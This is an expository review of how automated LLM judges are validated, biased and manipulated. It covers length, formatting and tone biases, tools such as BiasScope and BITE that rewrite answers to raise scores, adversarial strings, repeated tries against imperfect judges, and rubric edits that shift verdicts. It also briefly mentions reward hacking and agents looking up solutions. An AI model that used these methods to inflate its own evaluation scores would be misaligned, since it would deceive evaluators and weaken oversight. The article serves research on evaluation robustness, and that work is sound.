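# How methods that improve automated judges could be used to manipulate their scores

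## Automated judges and the two uses of a method that improves them

An automated judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. Most researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread because earlier automatic measures worked poorly on open-ended answers (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *From Generation to Judgment*). The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words a text shares with a reference text, but a good answer may share very few. People grade such answers better than these measures do, but human grading is slow and expensive.

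Researchers look for ways to make automated judges more accurate, and much of what they find can also be used to manipulate the judges' scores. For example, judges that compare two answers are sensitive to which one comes first. The usual remedy is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Researchers who measure this preference to cancel it also learn how to tilt a comparison by choosing the order. A method is called dual use when it can serve both its intended purpose and a harmful one. Some researchers warn of this risk in their own papers.

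*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of automated judges into measuring how well a model performs, improving a model (the judge's verdicts serve as rewards or feedback during training) and producing data, for instance by labelling examples. The public mostly sees the first use, in benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) and the leaderboards that rank models by benchmark score. Automated judges are now also used in peer review. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of 22,977 papers one AI-written review, although the rules in AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) required humans to make every decision.

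A wrong verdict on a leaderboard misleads readers, but one used in training probably does more lasting harm, because training pushes the model towards whatever earned the reward.

### The judge as a function

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 studies, define a judge by a short formula:

R = P(X, C)

X is the answer or answers being judged. C is the context, which holds the evaluator's instructions and often a rubric, the written criteria for the judge to apply. R is the result, which may be a score, a label or a preference, sometimes with an explanation. P is the judge, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

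Many evaluators also give the judge a reference answer, which they take as correct, to use as a standard. Al Masoud and colleagues do not list it among the things that C may hold, and *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) makes it a separate, optional input. The classification matters little, and it is simplest to count the reference as part of C because it comes from the evaluator, as the instructions and the rubric do.

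In pointwise judging, X contains one answer, which the judge scores on its own. In pairwise judging, X contains two answers, and the judge chooses the better one. Li, Dong and colleagues note that the two methods often disagree. For example, a judge may give answer A five points and answer B four, but choose B when comparing the two directly. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

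### From a prompt to a leaderboard

*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, published by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives enough detail to trace how a single answer is scored. The firm's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations. One of them is HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions refined from the older benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

The model under test receives a question and a standard prompt that asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. It has no tools and gets one attempt. Its reply is X. The evaluator sends the reply and the benchmark's official judge prompt to the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which checks whether the answer matches the reference. R is either "correct" or "incorrect". The model's HLE-Diamond score is the share of correct verdicts over the 1,000 questions, and it makes up 10% of the Index.

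One changed verdict moves the benchmark score by 0.1 points and the Index by 0.01, but errors in the same direction add up. If a model answers 600 questions correctly, and the judge accepts all of those and a tenth of the 400 wrong answers, the model scores 64 instead of 60 and gains 0.4 points on the Index.

Other parts of the same Index use judges differently. For GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, the judge receives the task, the answer and one rubric criterion at a time. It does not receive the source document or the model's name. An attempt counts towards the headline score only if it passes every criterion. AA-Briefcase, which simulates weeks of office work, includes pairwise judging, in which a judge picks the submission with the deeper analysis or the more professional presentation, and a statistical model turns many of these choices into a rating.

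### Where a method can take hold

The formula has few parts, so a method can improve judging in only a few ways. Training on human verdicts, or on those of a stronger model, changes the weights. A better rubric, a reference answer or a set of worked examples changes C. A rule about the form of answers, or a step that cleans them before judging, changes X. Some research only adds to what people know about P's errors. That knowledge has an effect once somebody uses it to choose a different judge, C or X.

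Each place can also be misused. Bad training data can corrupt the weights, a slanted rubric can shift the verdicts, and an answer can contain text that the judge wrongly rewards. Al Masoud and colleagues sort attacks by whether they corrupt the judge in training or manipulate it afterwards, and they put rubric edits in the first group. This is odd under their own formula, because a rubric edit leaves the weights alone and works through C. Inspecting a judge's weights and training data won't reveal a problem in its rubric.

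An attack's success also depends on where it is placed. Al Masoud and colleagues review a study in which Maloyan and Namiot compared attacks placed in the submitted text with attacks on the evaluation prompt. Attacks on the prompt had a success rate 15 percentage points higher on average, but few outsiders can edit an evaluator's prompt, while anyone who submits an answer controls its text.

### Validation by agreement with people

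Evaluators usually justify a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human graders. For example, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, had six annotators each label whether 30 responses broke a given rule, and had the judge label the same responses. The judge agreed with a human 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as two humans agreed with each other (88.9%).

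Raw agreement flatters a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. Many studies therefore add Cohen's kappa:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader gives each verdict. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The *EUDAIMONIA* judge reached 0.71, and the human pairs 0.76. The correction for chance can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, lists a study with 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59.

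Correlation, another common measure, is even weaker. A judge that scores every answer one point higher than people do correlates perfectly with their scores but never agrees with them. Partly for this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) follows its correlation test with a second test that compares each judge's kappa with a human baseline of 0.801.

The human ratings are also an unreliable basis for comparison. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers in which automated judges rated the fluency of news summaries from SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings. Only one of the three gave its judge the definition of fluency that the human raters had used. When a judge and human raters are assessing different things, it is hard to say what their agreement measures.

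Even when validation is done well, high agreement is weak evidence that a judge resists manipulation, because agreement is averaged over ordinary answers, which a manipulator doesn't submit. For example, a judge might pass any answer with some odd feature, right or wrong. A system that put the feature into every answer would then get a perfect score. But if only one ordinary answer in a thousand has the feature, the flaw lowers the judge's agreement by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A sample of 90 responses, the number in the *EUDAIMONIA* check, would contain no answer with the feature about nine times in ten.

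Several results suggest that real judges have gaps of this kind:

- The healthcare review reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with human annotators when it checked medical concepts (κ = 0.78), and far less well once somebody had altered the concepts (κ = 0.24).
- *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges that label outputs as harmful or harmless. On material from adversarial tests many of them did little better than guessing, whatever their validation scores on standard data.
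- *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites work on "null models", which return the same output whatever the question, and which nonetheless won surprisingly often on some automatically judged benchmarks.

The first two results show judges failing on unfamiliar material, which is a milder problem than someone manipulating their scores. The third result is closer to manipulation.

Consistency does not guarantee that a judge will resist manipulation either. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) asked two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to compare 100 pairs of answers. The models' verdicts were highly stable when the researchers repeated the question or neutrally asked them to reconsider. When the researchers instead argued for the answer that the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts flipped, and claims that experts disagreed were especially effective.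 But in a control where the favoured answer did not depend on the first verdict, 19% of verdicts changed, with no net movement towards the favoured answer. The verdicts were therefore easier to change than to steer towards a chosen answer. Many evaluation pipelines also collect only one verdict, so there is no opportunity to argue with the judge afterwards.

Chehbouni and colleagues draw on an old distinction in measurement theory between random and systematic error. Random error scatters repeated measurements, while systematic error pushes them all in the same direction, which someone can learn and exploit. Random error mostly averages out over 1,000 questions, but it becomes harmful when a system is allowed more than one attempt.

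### Eight tries against an imperfect judge

Take a judge that wrongly accepts 10% of wrong answers. This share is the judge's false-positive rate. A system that knows none of the answers and submits one guess per task will pass a tenth of the tasks. Now let it try eight wrong answers on each task and keep any that the judge accepts. If the errors are independent, all eight fail with probability 0.9^8, or about 43%. At least one passes in

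1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57%

of tasks. The judge is exactly as accurate as before, and the system still knows nothing. The general expression, 1 − (1 − q)^T for T tries that each pass with probability q, also appears in *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how checking improves reliability.

The trick works only if the developer can find out which try passed. A benchmark that accepts one answer and reports only a total score doesn't reveal this, but a developer who can privately run the same judge, or a close copy of it, can check every try.

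The 57% figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent across tries, which is doubtful. Suppose the judge never errs on half of the tasks and accepts a fifth of wrong answers on the other half, which still averages 10%. Eight tries then succeed on 83% of the second half, or about 42% of all tasks. In the extreme case, the judge accepts every wrong answer on a tenth of the tasks and none elsewhere. Eight tries then succeed no more often than one, and the share stays at 10%. Concentrating the errors in some tasks always lowers the figure below 57%, because extra tries add nothing on tasks where the judge accepts every wrong answer or none.

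The same thing happens with correct answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. The figure calculated from the measured solve rates is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

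This helps the evaluator only against blind repetition. Clustered errors can be predicted, and a system that has learned which wrong answers the judge accepts needs only one try. Correlation also weakens the obvious defence, which is to ask several judges. Iyengar studied the verdicts of eight judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems from MATH-500. A judge picked at random accepted 51% of them, well above the 10% in the example. If eight judges with that error rate had erred independently, about 15% of the wrong answers would have fooled six or more, but a third did. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers slightly, to 53%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls cut it by a quarter. A panel can therefore help, depending on whether the judges share their mistakes.

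The false-positive rate also depends on the system being judged. Iyengar measured how often the original tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, pass programs that a stricter set of tests rejects. They passed 1.5% of such programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. These are fixed tests, not language models, but a more capable system's mistakes probably look more like correct work to a language-model judge too. If the judge's errors were independent, at least one of eight wrong programs would pass on 11% of tasks at the lower rate and on 95% at the higher.

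Extra tries cannot raise the share of accepted answers that are right. *Odds Law* explains that a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which it accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, this ratio is 9.5. For a system that is right half the time, about 90% of accepted answers are then right. For a system that is right 5% of the time, one in three is. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this limit in programming tasks, where in many cases a weaker model with unlimited tries could not match a single attempt by a strong one.

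### Who can move a score

Four parties have some hold on a judge's verdicts.

The developer who submits a system controls X, at least indirectly, and decides how much to tune it to the judge. The person who runs the evaluation controls C, picks the judge and decides which results to publish. The supplier of the judge, or of its training data, controls the weights. The fourth party is the scored model. If training rewards a high verdict, a model can drift, without anyone intending it, towards reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Stroebl and colleagues only name this as a risk of training on imperfect checks, but other researchers have measured it with judges. Models that act as agents can also bypass the judging. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark in its Index, Artificial Analysis runs a scanner over each agent's record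 of actions and gives zero to any attempt it flags for looking up the solution.

A company can both supply a benchmark's judge and have its own models on the leaderboard, as OpenAI does with HLE-Diamond. Chehbouni and colleagues note that judges tend to favour answers from their own model family, though OpenAI's dual role is not evidence of wrongdoing. To reduce this kind of bias on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis draws its judges from panels of three models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

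A score can also change without manipulation. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges on three benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it had selected for strong agreement with human judgment, and updated the tasks and grading of a fourth. Most models moved by less than a point on the Index, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points even though the model itself had not changed. This was an honest improvement in measurement, because the firm announced the change, gave its reasons and rescored every model. Scores can also be wrong by accident, since the judge that passes a tenth of wrong answers misstates a score even when everyone involved is honest.

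Manipulation, by contrast, moves a score away from what it is supposed to measure by exploiting or altering the judge. It is usually identified by intent, but intent is hard to prove, and harder to define when the scored model did the manipulating. A more practical test is whether quality changed along with the score. This requires a held-out check, which is a test of correctness that neither the judge nor the system being scored can see. Stroebl and colleagues used the extra hidden tests in HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. Among programs that had passed the original tests, those by weak models failed the hidden tests more often than those by strong models. The researchers would have missed this gap if they had used the original tests both to select programs and to grade them. A held-out check can show that a score is inflated, but distinguishing cheating from bad luck takes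 other evidence, such as a record of who could see the judge's verdicts and how many answers they tried.

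## Finding a judge's biases, and using them to raise scores

A judge is biased if something that should not matter, such as the length of an answer, shifts its verdicts in a consistent direction. Once somebody has measured a bias, evaluators can correct for it, but submitters can also exploit it.

### Length, formatting, tone and position

Apart from judges' preference for their own outputs, the best-studied biases concern length, formatting, tone and position (the order in which the judge sees the answers).

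In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and asked four judges to choose between summaries of the same article. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one won 57%.

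A longer summary may also contain more information, so a judge's preference for it doesn't prove bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried to isolate the effect of length by padding answers to almost three times their length without making them better. He also compared answers in markdown (simple markup for headings, bold type and lists) with the same content in plain prose. His bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer, so 0 means no preference.

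| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting mattered more than length for most of these judges. Markdown might simply be easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge a small sample of 30 pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every automated judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

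Tone can strongly affect some judges' verdicts. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same bias tests on seven LLM judges and eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of text. When the better answer was given a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. LLM judges released in 2026 were less biased overall, though the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge.

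Studies disagree on how much the order of two answers affects a judge's verdict. The judges in Soumik's study showed almost no preference for either position when the two answers were identical (at most 0.04), and Lukassen and colleagues report that the 2026 LLM judges hardly ever changed a verdict when two answers swapped places. But when Zarei and colleagues made their summaries equal in length and required a winner, swapping them reversed between 24% and 53% of the outcomes. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one set of long texts.

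The choice of pairs probably explains much of the difference. Soumik's judges could declare a tie, and one answer in each of Lukassen and colleagues' pairs was known to be better. Zarei and colleagues forced a choice between summaries of similar quality, and they suggest that a judge relies on position when it detects little other difference between the answers. Consistent with this, letting judges declare a tie and making them assess each criterion first cut disagreements between the two orders by 44% to 65%. However, the pairs on which verdicts flipped were hardly more alike in wording than the rest, which fits the explanation less well.

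Judges differ in which position they favour. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test in five languages, judges on average favoured the first answer in every language. *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 pairs on which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 794 of them it chose the second answer in both orders. Asking twice in opposite orders deals with either preference. The remaining inconsistency may do less damage than it seems to, because *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that the comparisons that dominate measures of inconsistency often matter least for the final ranking. Position is also the least useful of the four biases for manipulation, because the evaluator sets the order, while the submitter controls an answer's length and appearance.

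### How BiasScope looks for unknown biases

Researchers found these biases by suspecting a particular feature and testing it. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated both parts. Their method, BiasScope, needs a judge to examine, a second "teacher" model, a starting list of seven known biases, and two sets of answer pairs in which one answer is better. In the main experiments the teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The first set of pairs came from RewardBench, a collection of varied tasks, and the second from JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs with objectively correct labels. The method then works as follows:

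1. The teacher picks a known bias at random for each pair in the first set and rewrites the worse answer to appeal to it, keeping the answer's conclusion as far as possible.
2. The judge compares the answers and explains its choices. Where it chose wrongly, it must also explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the tendency behind each mistake and merges tendencies that overlap.
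4. For each new candidate, the teacher rewrites all the wrong answers in the second set to match it. If the judge now makes more errors than it did on the original pairs, the candidate joins the list of biases.
5. The process repeats with the longer list, for up to four rounds.

Lai and colleagues ran BiasScope on seven open judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The number of biases it reported per judge ranged from 14 for Qwen3-8B to 48 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. One was "novelty bias", a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. Rewriting wrong answers to match the reported biases raised judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

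A judge with more biases was not necessarily more vulnerable. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the most biases, but its error rate rose by only 4.5 points, compared with 10.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B, which had 19 biases. The smaller model was already wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, which is close to chance, so it had little accuracy left to lose.

The number of biases is also less reliable than it looks, because BiasScope accepts any rise in errors, however small. For Qwen3-8B, a bias called "moral licensing" qualified by raising the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, or two or three pairs out of 620. The same judge's list also includes both an "educational value bias" and an "educational bias", which may overlap.

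Length may also explain more of the effect than the researchers suggest. They checked two judges on RewardBench, where the rewritten answers were about 30% longer than the originals and raised error rates by roughly 21 points. After they cut the answers back to their original length, only 2.2 points of the rise remained. This supports their conclusion that length isn't the whole cause. But cutting an answer also removes some of the other changes, so the share due to length alone is unclear.

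The biases carried over to stronger judges, which is the most important result for manipulation. Lai and colleagues used ten biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B to write 6,200 new versions of the JudgeBench pairs. They kept the pairs that fooled a larger model, Qwen3-32B, in both answer orders, and the 1,178 that remained after human checks became JudgeBench-Pro. Five stronger judges had error rates on it that were on average 25.9 percentage points higher than on JudgeBench. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% to 74.7%, far worse than guessing, while the most resistant judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, went from 11.9% to 20.4%. Part of the increase must come from the filter, which favoured questions that were already hard. Still, a cheap open model seems to be enough to find weaknesses that also matter in an expensive proprietary one.

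BiasScope's output can also help improve a judge. Lai and colleagues added wrong answers that exploit biases to a set of training examples and retrained two of the small judges on the modified set. Errors on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3% for Mistral-7B and from 21.5% to 20.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains were small, but training on the same examples without the additions made both judges worse. Lai and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that people could also use the method for attacks.

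### Removing length and style from a score

An evaluator who cannot retrain a judge can correct its verdicts afterwards, usually with regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. The evaluator measures style and includes it as a covariate, a factor whose effect can then be subtracted.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents such a correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the tested model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the score is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. This score was very sensitive to length. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

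The correction begins by fitting this formula to the judge's verdicts (slightly simplified here):

P(win) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. θ is how much better the model is than the baseline. In the second term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so an already long answer gains little from being longer. The last term accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions, where γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline and ψ is how strongly this affects the comparison. Once the regression has estimated these numbers, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and recalculates the probability to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as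 long as the baseline's.

For example, suppose θ is −0.2, φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. If the model's answer to a question is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, length contributes 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61. The total is then 0.41, which gives the model a 60% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.2 and the chance is 45%, so the model seemed better than the baseline only because its answer was longer. The published score is the average of these length-corrected probabilities over all instructions.

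With the correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions to be concise or detailed. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to Chatbot Arena itself, under the name "style control". It corrects human votes, but the method works equally well for a judge's verdicts:

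P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and the leaderboard ranks models by β alone. The z terms measure differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages, and each γ (unrelated to the γ in the earlier formula) is the effect of one feature. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers and then rescaled. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) is therefore small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but large between answers of 20 and 40.

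Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Controlling for all four moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so the coefficient for lists then included part of the effect of length. Each coefficient therefore depends on which other features are in the regression.

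Style can also correlate with quality. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and often better, so a correction for length may remove some of the credit the answer deserves. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and says that solving it would require randomised trials.

### Gaming the correction itself

Submitters can also exploit a correction for bias. Dubois and colleagues tested their length correction by altering GPT-4's answers so that the poor ones were also short. The regression then attributed the losses to length, so removing the length term largely cancelled them. The altered answers scored 3.7% on the original benchmark and 25.9% after correction. The researchers then added a small penalty on φ, the length coefficient, so that the regression would attribute losses to the model's quality first. This cut the altered answers' score to 12.2%.

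They also tried two simpler corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length ("length-normalised"). The other calculates separate win rates for the model's longer and shorter answers, then averages the two ("length-balanced").

| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation when told to be concise or detailed | Points gained by the altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
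| Uncorrected | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled, with penalty | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

All three corrections reduced the effect of length, but each introduced a weakness that the uncorrected score didn't have. Even without the penalty, the altered answers got a lower length-controlled score than ordinary versions of GPT-4, which got 30% or more. The experiment shows that a correction can reward bad answers, but a submitter with good answers would have scored higher by leaving them unchanged.

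### From a list of biases to a higher score

From a measurement of a judge's bias, a submitter can learn which feature to change, in which direction, and roughly how much the score would rise. The coefficient an evaluator subtracts to correct for the bias is the amount a submitter can gain where scores aren't corrected. Submitters can also learn from a published correction which features it doesn't adjust for.

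Early attacks did not rely on a list like this. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) used phrases of at most four words that raised the scores of many different texts. Most of the phrases read oddly, so evaluators could try to filter out improbable wording. However, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that such filters catch only some attacks.

Newer judges vary in how well they resist manipulation. According to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o accepted some nearly empty answers as correct up to 35% of the time, and two open models accepted others 60% to 90% of the time. Judges that the researchers specially trained did much better. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), short strings appended to wrong solutions fooled two Llama-based judges in 27.5% and 58.1% of cases, but Qwen- and Gemma-based judges in at most 23%. These figures count a case as a success if any of several hundred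 strings worked, so a single string would succeed less often. A judge's model family and training seem to matter at least as much as its age.

Changes of style are harder to spot because the result looks like an ordinary answer. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) built a program called BITE that changes an answer's style while trying to preserve its meaning. It draws on biases reported in earlier research. BITE uses only the judge's scores, not its weights, and had 25 rounds of feedback per question in the experiments. The judges were o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

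BITE raised scores by an average of between 1.35 points (Llama) and 2.01 points (Qwen) on a nine-point scale. It raised the score by at least one point in 94% or more of pointwise cases, and flipped the verdict in the submitter's favour in 65% to 79% of pairwise ones. On AlpacaEval, pointwise scores rose more for factual questions (2.85 points) than for questions of opinion (1.85 points).

In a second set of experiments, the program chose changes at random from the same list, and factual AlpacaEval scores still rose by 2.73 points, so the published list contributed much more than BITE's ability to learn about a particular judge. But a program that only polished the wording, without the list, gained 1.86 points over the same number of rounds. Much of BITE's success must come from ordinary rewriting and from keeping the best of many attempts, which also favours scores that were high by luck.

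"Meaning-preserving" is also slightly too strong. GPT-5 rated how well each kind of change kept the original meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Most kinds scored above 0.9, but one scored only 0.717.

Judges had different weaknesses. Adding length raised scores from all five, but one formatting feature raised scores from two judges and lowered them from two others. Answers tuned to one judge often did not score higher with another. In a test based on automated paper review, the average score from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 5.67 to 7.63, while o3-mini's rose only from 7.43 to 7.67. Using a judge that submitters have not been able to practise on might therefore give an evaluator some protection, though this would weaken once submitters could query that judge too.

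### Features that the correction does not measure

Yang and colleagues applied a form of style control to BITE's answers, but it made almost no difference to the scores. On AlpacaEval, the edited answers averaged 8.55 before the correction and 8.57 after it, while the original answers went from 6.35 to 6.39. The gap stayed at about 2.2 points. A more flexible regression with 18 style features was hardly any better.

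The researchers conclude that BITE exploits preferences too subtle for these features to capture. This may be right, but they also found that every judge rewarded length, so a correction that removed this reward should have lowered the edited answers' scores somewhat. The regression may have underestimated even the effects it was meant to measure.

Unmeasured features are a problem for any correction of this type. In the earlier numerical example, suppose all the model's answers also have an unmeasured feature that the judge likes, worth 0.5. The regression has no term for it, so its effect is included in θ, the estimate of the model's quality. θ rises from −0.2 to 0.3, and the corrected chance of winning rises from 45% to 57%, although the answers are no better.

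A correction can fail to remove the effect of a feature it measures if that feature never varies. AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length separately for each model. If a model's answers were always longer than the baseline's by the same amount, its data could not be used to estimate how it would score at equal length. The penalty on the length coefficient φ would then cause most of the model's advantage to be attributed to the model term θ.

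Evaluators can add more features as they discover them. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer to the original four features. But the list has no obvious end, and each addition carries the same risk of subtracting something that makes answers better.

Other defences don't require a complete list. Yang and colleagues randomly varied the wording of the judge's prompt, which cut BITE's average gain from 3.11 points to 1.77 in one test. A detector built to catch hidden instructions in answers flagged none of the answers BITE had edited. The strongest defence was to have another model rewrite every answer in a plain style before judging. On AlpacaEval, this lowered the edited answers' score from 8.55 to 6.67, close to the 6.29 that the original answers received after rewriting. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the edited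 and original answers scored almost the same after rewriting, at 5.51 and 5.45, but rewriting had lowered the original answers' score from 6.09. The rewriter may have damaged them or removed formatting that made them clearer. The method also requires an extra model call for every answer, and it can't be used when presentation is part of what the benchmark measures.

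## Refining the rubric, and shifting what the judge prefers

Evaluators can also improve a judge by rewriting its rubric, which requires no retraining. Because the judge applies the rubric to every answer, a single edit can shift all of its verdicts.

### Why evaluators rewrite rubrics

A rubric whose only criterion is "quality" leaves the meaning of that word up to the judge. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments, and advises developers to write clear criteria for each aspect of a task and to compare the judge's grades closely with those of human experts. People's standards also change as they grade, which Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) call "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* People need criteria to grade answers, but they learn which criteria they care about by grading.

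*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found that adding context and a few representative examples to a rubric tended to bring judges closer to human raters, while more complex rubrics tended to do the opposite. But an edit that helps one judge can hurt another. On one set of student essays, the paper's revised criterion for organisation raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.497 to 0.544 but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.547 to 0.529, as measured by Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders rank the same items.

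Models now do some of this rewriting. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025), a model compares its own essay scores with human scores and revises the rubric to bring the two closer. The method in *Rubricon* (2026) tests draft rubrics on example answers, so it needs no new human labels. The paper still recommends that experts review the result.

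Making judges more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most and had a model clarify them. On the SummEval news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure for several graders that corrects for chance. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

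### How a new version is accepted

Evaluators therefore usually test a new rubric against human labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Several people rate each item, the evaluator combines their ratings into one label, and the evaluator scores the judge by how often it matches that label. A new rubric replaces the old one if the judge matches the labels at least as often with it. Guerdan and colleagues mainly object to forcing a single label on items that people reasonably read in different ways. In their test on toxic comments, the standard procedure selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their alternative selected.

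Even with perfect labels, this procedure tests the rubric only on the benchmark. Evaluators then use the judge on other material, the target domain, where they often have few or no human labels, so they have to assume that a rubric that works on the benchmark also works there.

### Two conditions for preference drift

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, studied what happens when this assumption fails. They define preference drift by two conditions. Let R be the old rubric and R′ the new one, and let A be the share of comparisons on which the judge agrees with a fixed reference, usually human labels:

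A_bench(R′) ≥ A_bench(R) − ε

A_target(R′) < A_target(R) − τ

The first condition is that agreement on the benchmark falls by no more than a small tolerance, ε. The second is that agreement on the target domain falls by more than a set margin, τ.

As an invented example, suppose ε is 1 percentage point and τ is 5. On 1,000 benchmark comparisons, the judge agrees with people 700 times under the old rubric and 705 times under the new one. On 1,000 comparisons from the target domain, agreement falls from 800 to 650. Both conditions hold. An evaluator who has labels only for the benchmark sees a gain of half a point and adopts the new rubric.

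The benchmark total can also hide changes in which benchmark items the judge gets wrong. The new rubric might have corrected 60 of the judge's old mistakes and introduced 55 new ones. The total improves by only five, but the new mistakes may all favor the same kind of response.

### What edited rubrics did to the judge

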